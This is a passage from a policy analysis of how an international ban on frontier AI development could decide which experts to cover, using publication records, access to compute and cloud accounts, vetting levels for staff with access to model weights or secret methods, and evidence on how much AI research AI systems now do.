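Requiring authorship of all five papers gives a far more plausible core team. The 2026 update found 31 people on all seven papers, the same number as on all of the first five, so these must be the same people. They may not all still work at DeepSeek, which has credited staff after they left. The 2025 study's labels for core contributors are unreliable. In the text, Zegart and Johnston name four people as core contributors to R1, but their table marks only one of them.

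A rule based on author position would be simpler to apply. In most machine-learning papers, the first author did much of the work and the last supervised it. But large companies often don't follow this convention. The DeepSeek-V3 report, for example, lists its authors alphabetically within each role, so the rule would choose among people in the same role by name.

A citation threshold would miss many relevant people and cover different ones each year. Zegart and Johnston found a median of 249 citations among all DeepSeek authors, 501 among the core team of 31 who appeared on every paper, and 338 among the 265 authors listed on the report accompanying OpenAI's o1 model. A threshold of 500 would exclude more than half of the o1 authors and about half of DeepSeek's core team. By June 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681, partly because other researchers had cited the group's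 2025 work. The same threshold would then have covered more than half of them, including people who had learned nothing new.

Any list would also lag behind the research. NeurIPS authors had to submit full papers by 6 May this year, received decisions on 24 September and present their work in December. A register built from the conference programme would start at least seven months late, and some authors would have changed jobs by then. Officials would also need a rule for removing people, since publication records are permanent.

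### What the leading companies still publish

The companies that matter most to a ban have become more secretive about their methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. For several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

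Stanford's finding concerns what companies disclose about their models, not how many papers their staff write. Large technology companies still publish a great deal. *AI研究格局巨變* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports Dmytro Lopushanskyy's count of the 5,356 papers accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together had 447, or about 8%, while Tsinghua University alone had 332.

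The number of papers an institution publishes therefore indicates little about how close it is to the frontier. MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, has 94 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2026. The Hoover researchers needed seven papers to cover DeepSeek's main language models from 2024 to April 2026. A rule that counted conference papers would put far more weight on the Munich academics than on DeepSeek's researchers.

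Companies sometimes name a model's contributors without publishing its methods, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The number of names is uncertain, since The Economist analysed 483 while Scher and colleagues counted 470.

Publication habits also differ between countries, which could cause trouble in an agreement between the United States and China. The Economist suggests that Chinese scientists may have stronger incentives to present at NeurIPS, because they often need top conference papers for promotion, and that China's culture of open models may encourage publication. Leading American researchers, by contrast, increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The same publication rule would therefore probably identify a larger share of China's experts than of America's, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to object.

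### When publishing leads to vetting

Besides any free-speech challenge, a rule based on publications would discourage researchers from publishing the evidence it relies on. A researcher who expects an interview or a travel restriction after her next paper can leave it unpublished, take her name off, use a pseudonym or describe the method as a medical application. Her employer can credit "the team" instead of listing people. These choices have few drawbacks, and none would break a law that only counted papers.

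If publishing brought people under the regime, those it most needs to cover would probably be the first to stop. Academics need papers to get jobs and grants, but engineers at frontier companies usually do not. Suppose officials flag 1,000 authors, of whom 200 work on frontier training and 800 are academics whose skills matter less. If 60% of the engineers and 10% of the academics stop publishing, 80 engineers and 720 academics remain on the list. The engineers' share falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody's knowledge has changed. These figures are invented, but the share will fall whenever engineers stop publishing at a higher rate than academics.

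Society would also lose papers unrelated to the ban. Someone who works on both training and safety might stop publishing on safety too, because any paper could draw attention to her. Conferences could also become places of conflict. FrenchWeb reports that NeurIPS faced a controversy this year over its policy on complying with international sanctions.

Officials could look for people who published steadily on large-scale training and then stopped. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably working on a bomb. Most people who stopped publishing would have ordinary reasons, such as joining a company that keeps its work private or leaving research, so officials could justify asking about their work but not restricting them on this basis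 alone.

Counting only papers that appeared before the government announced its plans would better limit the incentive problem. Researchers could not avoid the rule by withholding papers that were already public, and the rule would not discourage them from publishing new ones as long as they believed the cutoff date would not move. The list would miss everyone who entered the field afterwards. That would matter less under MIRI's draft agreement, which would forbid publication of the most relevant new work anyway.

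### Using papers as leads

Papers are most useful for finding candidates whom officials can then check by other means. A paper on a scheduled topic would place its authors in a review pool, with no legal consequences. An official would first confirm each author's identity from a second source, such as the email address on the paper or a profile the author maintains. The official would then ask what the author contributed, and would apply the regime's restrictions only if the answer or other evidence showed that the author met a separate test, such as having worked on a scheduled training run.

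The work would be manageable if the pool were narrow. If a tenth of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 entered it and each review took one official half a day, the reviews would occupy about six people for a year. The same officials could compare published author lists with the staff lists that companies certify. This could reveal engineers whom a company had left off its list, because the company cannot easily remove their names from papers that thousands of people have already downloaded.

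Officials should not clear someone for having no publications, because a search of papers would miss a cluster engineer who has never published.

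## Covering people with access to large amounts of compute

Cluster engineers need a computing cluster even if they have never published, so officials could start by identifying who controls the machines. Most computing power in AI, which researchers call "compute", comes from specialised chips. These are much easier to count than skill, which spreads whenever someone teaches it. Each chip can only be in one place, chips have serial numbers and invoices, and few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those chips.

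Chips that have already been sold are harder to follow. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. A rule that covers people based on their access to chips will therefore work best at the largest data centres, where a list of employers would already cover many of the users, and worst for small groups outside the known companies.

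### MIRI's thresholds in chips and days

MIRI's draft agreement measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Chips that share a site or work together over a network would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit if they total more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which are equivalent to about 18 H100s.

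Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to fit the draft's limits on training runs. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second in a low-precision (8-bit) format. They assume that training uses half that capacity, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The rental costs below assume a price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Training computation | Rule above this level in MIRI's draft | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
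|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | $7,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days | $70,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | $700,000 |

The cluster limit works well with the 10²⁴ ban, since two years is a long time to keep a project secret and its machines running. It works less well with the 10²³ limit. Anyone can already download many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to prevent people from heavily modifying these models, but someone with an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could exceed the 10²³ limit in under eleven weeks.

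At a low threshold, renting the compute for a run that needs approval costs about as much as a few good laptops. A rule covering anyone who could pay for such a run would therefore include many doctoral students with research grants.

### Whose names to put beside the chips

Each state would have 120 days to send the coalition a register of its clusters above the limit, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The draft does not require the names of the people who use the clusters. A drafter could require operators to add names, but would first have to decide which kinds of access count.

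| Role | What the person can do | Record that identifies the person | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Move, sell or rent out the chips | Purchase and company records | Licence |
| Administrator | Open accounts and raise their limits | System permissions | Vetting |
| Engineer who launches large jobs | Start a training run | Job logs | Licence |
| Budget manager | Pay for a run | Signed approvals | Duty to report |
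| Cloud customer | Start a run in someone else's building | Contract and billing records | Identity check |
| Repair technician | Handle the machines | Door logs | Vetting |

Administrators belong on the list even if they have never trained a model, because they can give themselves or a friend permission to start a large run. A budget manager learns little about training but usually knows when someone is planning a large run. Requiring her to report unusual requests would be more useful than restricting her travel.

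A rule that covered every kind of access would include people who could not break the ban. For example, a university laboratory might have three servers with eight H100 chips each. Under the draft, the chips might move to a monitored facility, and the laboratory would continue to use them remotely. The professor, an administrator, twelve students with accounts and the head of department who approved the purchase would all have access in some sense, but the 24 chips would have to run without interruption for 16 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

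The number of covered people would also depend on how owners divide their chips. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts American capacity at roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If laboratories like this one held all of it, the rule would cover 875,000 people. If it were all in clusters of 10,000 chips with 200 users each, the rule would cover 28,000. Both cases are hypothetical, but the second is probably closer to the truth, because Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Cloud companies divide such data centres among many customers, however, so the real figure could be well above 28,000.

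A better test is how much computation someone can start without another person's approval. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, which 130 chips can provide in 90 days. The regime could cover anyone whose account allows that much use in a quarter, and anyone who can raise an account's limit to that level. This would exclude the university laboratory, whose 24 chips provide only about 52,000 hours a quarter. Cluster operators already hold most of the evidence, because their scheduling software usually records who started each job and how many chips it used. But they would have to end shared accounts and name a person responsible for any job that a program starts.

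People lose their access to compute when they resign, so a list of current account holders, like a current payroll, omits those who have left. Such a list is a good basis for licensing training runs but a poor one for controlling the movement of experts.

### How quickly the line moves

Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. That is below the threshold of MIRI's ban, and 16 H100s could do the computation in nine months instead of 20 years.

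Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar capability and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold a year. It had little data, however, and describes its method as quite unreliable. Barnett's range is threefold to sixtyfold.

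| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10²⁵ | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 34 days |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 7 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 49 minutes |

Three years of sixtyfold progress is hard to believe, but a drafter would have to change the rule even for the difference between threefold and sixfold. At either rate, someone with a cluster too small to declare could, within a year of starting, reach the capabilities that now take 10²⁵ operations to train.

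A ban might also slow the fall in the computation needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they rebalanced the size of models against the amount of training data. Both save more computation in bigger runs, and the computation used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If this is right, developers confined to runs below 10²⁴ FLOP would see smaller savings than the historical average suggests. However, the argument extrapolates from experiments, and an average can't predict a sudden jump. In the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor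 of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, officials would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate. At threefold a year, 16 H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and 0.6 after three. Two high-end gaming cards provide roughly that much, so the regime would cover some people who play video games. Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a roughly 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing power per dollar, which would lower the price of 16 H100-equivalents from $500,000 to about $230,000 in three years.

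If the draft's restrictions on research failed to slow these trends, the list of people with enough chips would soon become too long to use.

The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately when delay would pose a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. That is reasonable for machines, which an operator can switch off for a month. But if the same numbers automatically determined who was covered, a change could place thousands of people under restrictions overnight. The regime should set a separate threshold for people and give them notice before lowering it.

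### What cloud providers must ask their customers

Cloud customers can train a model without owning a chip, so the regime would need providers to know who they are. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check customers' identities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described two main duties. Providers would run a "Customer Identification Program" to identify foreign customers and report on them to the department, and they would report transactions in which a foreign person might train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

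The proposal did not specify how large such a model would have to be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commerce Secretary would set the technical parameters and publish them later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Even if the department had adopted it, a ban would need a broader rule, because the proposal did not require providers to identify American customers.

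Two rules from 2026 address the problem through chip sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed the conditions for exporting certain chips to China. It requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The second rule concerns data centres in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule in November to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that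 already serve the affected customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence to continue.

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), from early December, counts 22 countries.

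The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's power. By MIRI's conversion, an H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's cluster limit. The American rule exists to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. If a ban used the same threshold, a customer just below it could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

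The record-keeping rules are more useful to copy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects sellers to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The seller must also consider whether a permitted customer is training models for a restricted one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

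The legal basis for relying on cloud records is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The agency also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. An American personnel control regime that relied on cloud records would be legally safer with its own statute.

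None of these rules requires providers to identify individual engineers. The 2026 rules classify customers by company and ownership, so a provider can comply without knowing which of a customer's 300 employees started a run. A personnel control regime would also require the provider to verify the identity of each person whose account can launch a large job, including at domestic customers, since a ban applies to them as well.

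### Rented and pooled chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a customer spreads a training run over several cloud providers to stay below the reporting threshold at each one. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. A provider cannot detect compute structuring alone. Providers would have to report smaller amounts to a common authority that could add up each person's use, and they would all have to verify identity in the same way. The American rule counts capacity across linked data centres only where they share resources and work as a unified whole.

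Training across many sites raises a different difficulty. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say policymakers often confuse distributed training, in which an organisation uses several clusters, with decentralised training, in which a community contributes the machines. New methods reduce how much data the sites must exchange. Start-ups have used decentralised methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier.

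The legal definition in MIRI's draft already covers distributed clusters, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are. Finding these clusters is harder, and so is deciding whom to cover. If 500 volunteers each lend a computer to a project, all 500 have access to part of a large cluster, but most of them only installed a program. The regime should cover the people who choose the model and run the coordinating software. The volunteers matter mainly as witnesses, and it would be enough to require them to leave the project once officials notify them.

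Some governments want to pool chips for lawful reasons. RAND estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, less than a tenth of the American total. It suggests that distributed training could make scattered European data centres usable for frontier work. The draft agreement would restrict research on the same methods, so European engineers who built such a system with public money could be put on the list after a ban.

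Barnett suggests several responses if these methods improve, including a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower size limit for them, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. He concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers, and that a lower size limit would make tracking more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection from the policy scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which no government could realistically control. His objection is strong against a rule meant to cover every owner of a graphics card, but weaker against one aimed at people who can start very large runs, at least while most of the computing power is in a few large data centres.

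### Theorists and technicians

No compute threshold would cover a theorist who works out a better optimiser on paper and tests it on one eight-chip server, though her idea could save a secret project millions of dollars. If the largest savings only appear in large runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, her idea would matter only once someone with far more chips took part, and the regime would cover that person. This does not address Scher and colleagues' worry that methods other than deep learning might need far less computation. Finding the theorist herself would require evidence from papers or former colleagues.

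A repair technician may be able to enter a hall with 100,000 chips every day without having an account on any of them or knowing how to train a model. Counting her as an expert would make the regime less precise and could keep her from taking a job abroad, for no benefit. But she could remove chips or tamper with the cameras and sensors that inspectors rely on, so vetting her makes sense, though only while she has access. She may also know where other chips are. Scher and colleagues suggest that states searching for undeclared clusters interview technicians with expertise in building data centres, and a technician is more likely to help if being interviewed does not restrict her travel.

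## Covering people with access to model weights, secret methods or AI that does research

A repair technician needs vetting because she can enter the data hall, whatever she knows about machine learning. Most security programmes apply the same reasoning to everyone, investigating people according to the harm they could do in their posts. American federal agencies, for example, use an Office of Personnel Management system that bases the depth of an investigation on how much damage misconduct in the post could cause. Nuclear position lists work in much the same way.

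The most dangerous kinds of access at an AI company are to unreleased model weights, secret training methods, and AI systems that can do research themselves. Weights are the easiest to guard because they are files on known machines.

### The five levels of the SL5 draft

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the top of a scale that RAND published in 2024. A company at this level could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, is writing a standard for reaching it. Version 0.1, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. Under this draft, a company would give every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for baseline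 corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights.

A companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, contains the full definitions. The draft standard itself specifies much of what each level would require.

| Level | Vetting | Duties the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure questionnaire and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
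| SenL-2 | Disclosure questionnaire | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure questionnaire | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Also follows custodian procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving |

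The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for American security clearances complete. At the two lowest levels, monitoring is limited to periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. It becomes more intensive at higher levels, and at SenL-5 the company closely watches how custodians use the most restricted systems. The company checks people again when they move up a level or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

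It is hard to tell how many people would need SenL-5. The description "custodian" suggests a few dozen. But the draft also puts every access point to the SL5 network, on which staff develop and train models, inside a "Red Zone", a shielded area where two authorised people must always be present. Only SenL-5 holders may enter one unescorted, and even SenL-4 holders need an escort the whole time.

If 1,000 researchers worked on that network at once and each SenL-5 holder could escort five colleagues, at least 167 of them would need SenL-5 just to escort the others, and they would get little other work done. The company would probably prefer to raise most of its researchers to SenL-5, and the post-employment restrictions written for custodians would then apply to nearly all of them. These numbers are invented, but the same draft could cover a few dozen people or a thousand, depending on how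 it is read.

The company would also decide which of its models are sensitive enough to need this protection, and its own security chief would certify the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. One reason for doubt is that the institute directors who certified staff for the payments to Soviet weapons scientists had their own reasons to include people.

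### Technology control plans

Companies that handle export-controlled technology already use a simpler version of this approach. A technology control plan sets out in writing who may see controlled material and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, proposes that AI companies adopt these plans, with vetting in three grades:

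- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on restricted lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities, would undergo a review of their "substantive contacts". These include regular travel to certain countries and continuing business or financial ties there.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the criteria that the government uses for security clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, along with continuous vetting.

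The middle grade includes evaluators because testing a model for weapons knowledge can draw out information that the law controls. An evaluator may therefore receive a controlled export even if no one sent a file. Access logs record who opened a stored document, so they would not capture this. Just Security therefore recommends that companies log what employees type into internal models and what the models return.

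The proposal responds to pressure on foreign staff, which had grown after a June 2026 export letter to Anthropic. It covers only foreign employees, so it would miss an American citizen who could copy the same weights. The SL5 draft avoids this gap by grading each post regardless of who holds it. A ban would need to do the same, since American engineers can emigrate too.

### What a company can find out about its staff

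A company can ask the same questions as a government investigator but has far fewer ways to check the answers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), ordinary commercial checks cover little besides criminal records and past employment. A clearance investigation also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, substance use and social media, and a false answer can lead to legal penalties as well as the loss of a job.

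Gekker and colleagues give two examples of what commercial checks miss. North Korean operatives have taken American technology jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and a court convicted one of Google's former engineers of taking AI trade secrets, which ran to thousands of pages, in order to help China. Better identity checks would help catch such operatives. The engineer already had his job and access, so close monitoring might have done more than another questionnaire.

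Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited, and the first open question in their draft is whether it can be enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA 2020), a trade association for the American intelligence sector, had already argued that the government should reconsider the statutes and policies that keep it from sharing personnel-security information with its contractors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among the main tasks of a proposed national programme.

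This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group of specialists contributed to several of these documents. Two employees of Irregular, an AI security company, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* and are also acknowledged in the SL5 draft. INSA's members would also benefit from the access it asks for. Still, no one in the group claims that a company could detect a trained foreign agent on its own, and the companies have little reason to invite the government into their hiring unless they believe they can't do it alone.

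The American government has offered companies some help with security. The White House issued its memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. That deadline fell on 3 October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", which could cover anything from general advice to a search of intelligence files. The offer could not support a ban by itself, because it is voluntary and a company that meant to break the rules could decline it.

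### California's disclosure rule

State law can also hinder background checks. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses a background report from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

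The obstacle is the disclosure, because the Act does not forbid the check itself. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The SL5 draft lists the related problem of whether companies can lawfully do the monitoring it requires in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

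Either solution has a disadvantage for the applicant. The right to a copy lets an applicant discover that an investigator has confused her with someone else, an easy mistake, as the catalogue records of DeepSeek's authors showed. If a government office only advises the company to refuse access, neither the applicant nor the company may ever learn why. A regime could reduce this risk by letting an independent reviewer with a clearance read the file for the applicant and question the investigator. The nuclear Human Reliability Program goes further and offers a hearing.

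### How security specialists rank background checks

Gekker and colleagues also provide the only ranking of personnel vetting against other AI security measures. They interviewed senior figures in the field, then held a workshop where 14 participants scored the measures for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each measure would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined a measure's importance with the effort it requires and the attention it already receives.

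The experts ranked government-supported background checks for sensitive staff at private AI companies tenth for cost-effectiveness, but not in the top ten for importance. Secure hardware for storing weights ranked eighth for importance. So the experts saw vetting as a useful supplement that nobody had done much about, and thought other measures mattered more.

With so few participants, a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. Some of the authors also work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand their employers' markets. The examples they give include some of the measures ranked against background checks, but not background checks themselves. The ranking concerns the security of AI systems in general, so it does not show how useful vetting would be for enforcing a ban.

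Even so, the result supports the nuclear programme's rule of trying physical and technical controls before adding a post to the list. The SL5 draft contains several such controls, including a requirement that two people, at least one of them a custodian, approve any operation on the weights. Another is a connection that physically limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the connection allows 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 116 days, even for a trusted insider.

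Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 will take at least five years and active government support, while the Task Force wants companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029. A ban that started before SL5 was ready would have to rely on weaker safeguards and, for a while, on vetting more people.

### Secret methods and the people who remember them

Limiting data transfers does little to protect a secret training method. A ten-page description might take up 30 kilobytes, which a connection limited to about 90 kilobytes per second would transfer in a third of a second. An engineer who remembers the method can also pass it on without transferring any files.

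*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a casual conversation or a conference talk can give one away. The experts consulted for the report thought that spies, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, were highly feasible routes for adversaries at every level of capability.

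The RAND researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that fewer people know the whole method. This also shortens the list of people whose departure would matter. But its use is limited in frontier training, where Luan's account suggests that the people in charge must understand most of the project. It also has to be done before a ban begins, because it can't remove what engineers already know.

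Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication in their two highest levels of protection. They do not recommend that companies adopt these levels, and they warn that doing so would probably reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because the restrictions affect daily work. A company that adopted them would in effect have its own movement controls, though only over current employees.

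The SL5 draft would grade posts by access to the most capable models and to critical security systems. It treats valuable research as something to protect, but knowing a secret method does not in itself move a post up the scale. If SenL-5 remained a small group of custodians, its post-employment restrictions would therefore be a poor way to control the movement of experts. Suppose a company has 40 custodians and 200 people who know its secret training methods, with ten people in both groups. Restricting the custodians would cover 5% of the people who know the methods, and 75% of those restricted would not know them. A regime meant to protect methods needs a separate criterion for knowledge of them.

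### People without a sensitive post

Role-based lists, like payrolls and lists of account holders, drop people who resign. INSA's definition of an insider, however, includes anyone who once had authorised access. Suppose a company keeps 200 sensitive posts filled and 15% of the holders leave each year. After three years there are 90 former holders, so the list covers 200 of the 290 people who have had access, or 69%. After five years it covers 57%.

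A ban would remove even more people from the list, because most of the posts would disappear when a company closed its training programme. The custodians would remain for as long as anyone stored the weights. Before the ban, drafters could record everyone who has held a sensitive post, as they could with employee lists.

The SL5 draft deals with departures through contracts, and only for SenL-5. Contracts may not be enough, at least in California, where the law voids most agreements that bar former employees from joining a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but it must first discover the theft, and it cannot stop an engineer from using general skills. Only a statute could reliably restrict where former staff work.

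None of these schemes covers people outside the participating companies. The Task Force's standard is meant for American laboratories, which may adopt or ignore it, and the presidential memorandum covers companies that volunteer. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) lists academics among the people whom foreign states target to obtain AI and other dual-use technology, but a professor who advises several laboratories may have no graded post at any of them.

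A rule about access to model weights has to cover only weights that the developer has not released. Everyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-R1 has access to its weights, and nobody could vet all of them. If a company released a model's weights, the people covered for their access to them would no longer be covered, unless they also had access to something else worth protecting.

### How much AI research AI systems now do

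Every approach so far to deciding whom the regime covers assumes that advancing AI depends on people. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is still mostly true but becoming less so.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Those ratings might be wrong about who made the decisive choice on a project, or too generous to work by a similar model. The share also depends on how one divides research into tasks, because leading a quarter of them is a smaller achievement if they were the easy ones.

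Even if the figure is taken at face value, researchers would still be needed. If supervision took no time, 74 people could do the work that 100 did before. A government would have almost as many experts to find, although the speed of the change should worry anyone writing a list meant to last ten years.

OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration*, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

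Both companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead, and both measured their own systems. An independent trial from July 2026 had more mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

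The trial covered only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The judges had written the original studies, so they knew the questions best but may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since appeared. The work was also very different from keeping a training run going on thousands of chips, and none of the three pieces of evidence shows whether an agent could do that without experienced staff.

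The three results are still reasonably consistent. Agents can do much of the coding and experimenting, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. If this division holds, a list of covered experts should give less weight to people who wrote training code and more to those who decided what to try.

Automation would also make a secret project harder to detect through interviews. In the earlier interview example, if agents allowed five people to do the work of fifty, the chance of exposure would fall from 72% to 12%, so missing any one of the five would matter more.

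### Whether users would need covering

Someone who uses an AI system that can do research may be able to do banned work without ever having trained a model. But covering everyone who uses such systems would make the list useless. By Karpathy's rough guesses, extending the rule from people with internal access to the most advanced systems to everyone who uses the best public ones professionally would make the list 4,000 times as long. Most of the people added would be programmers with no interest in training models.

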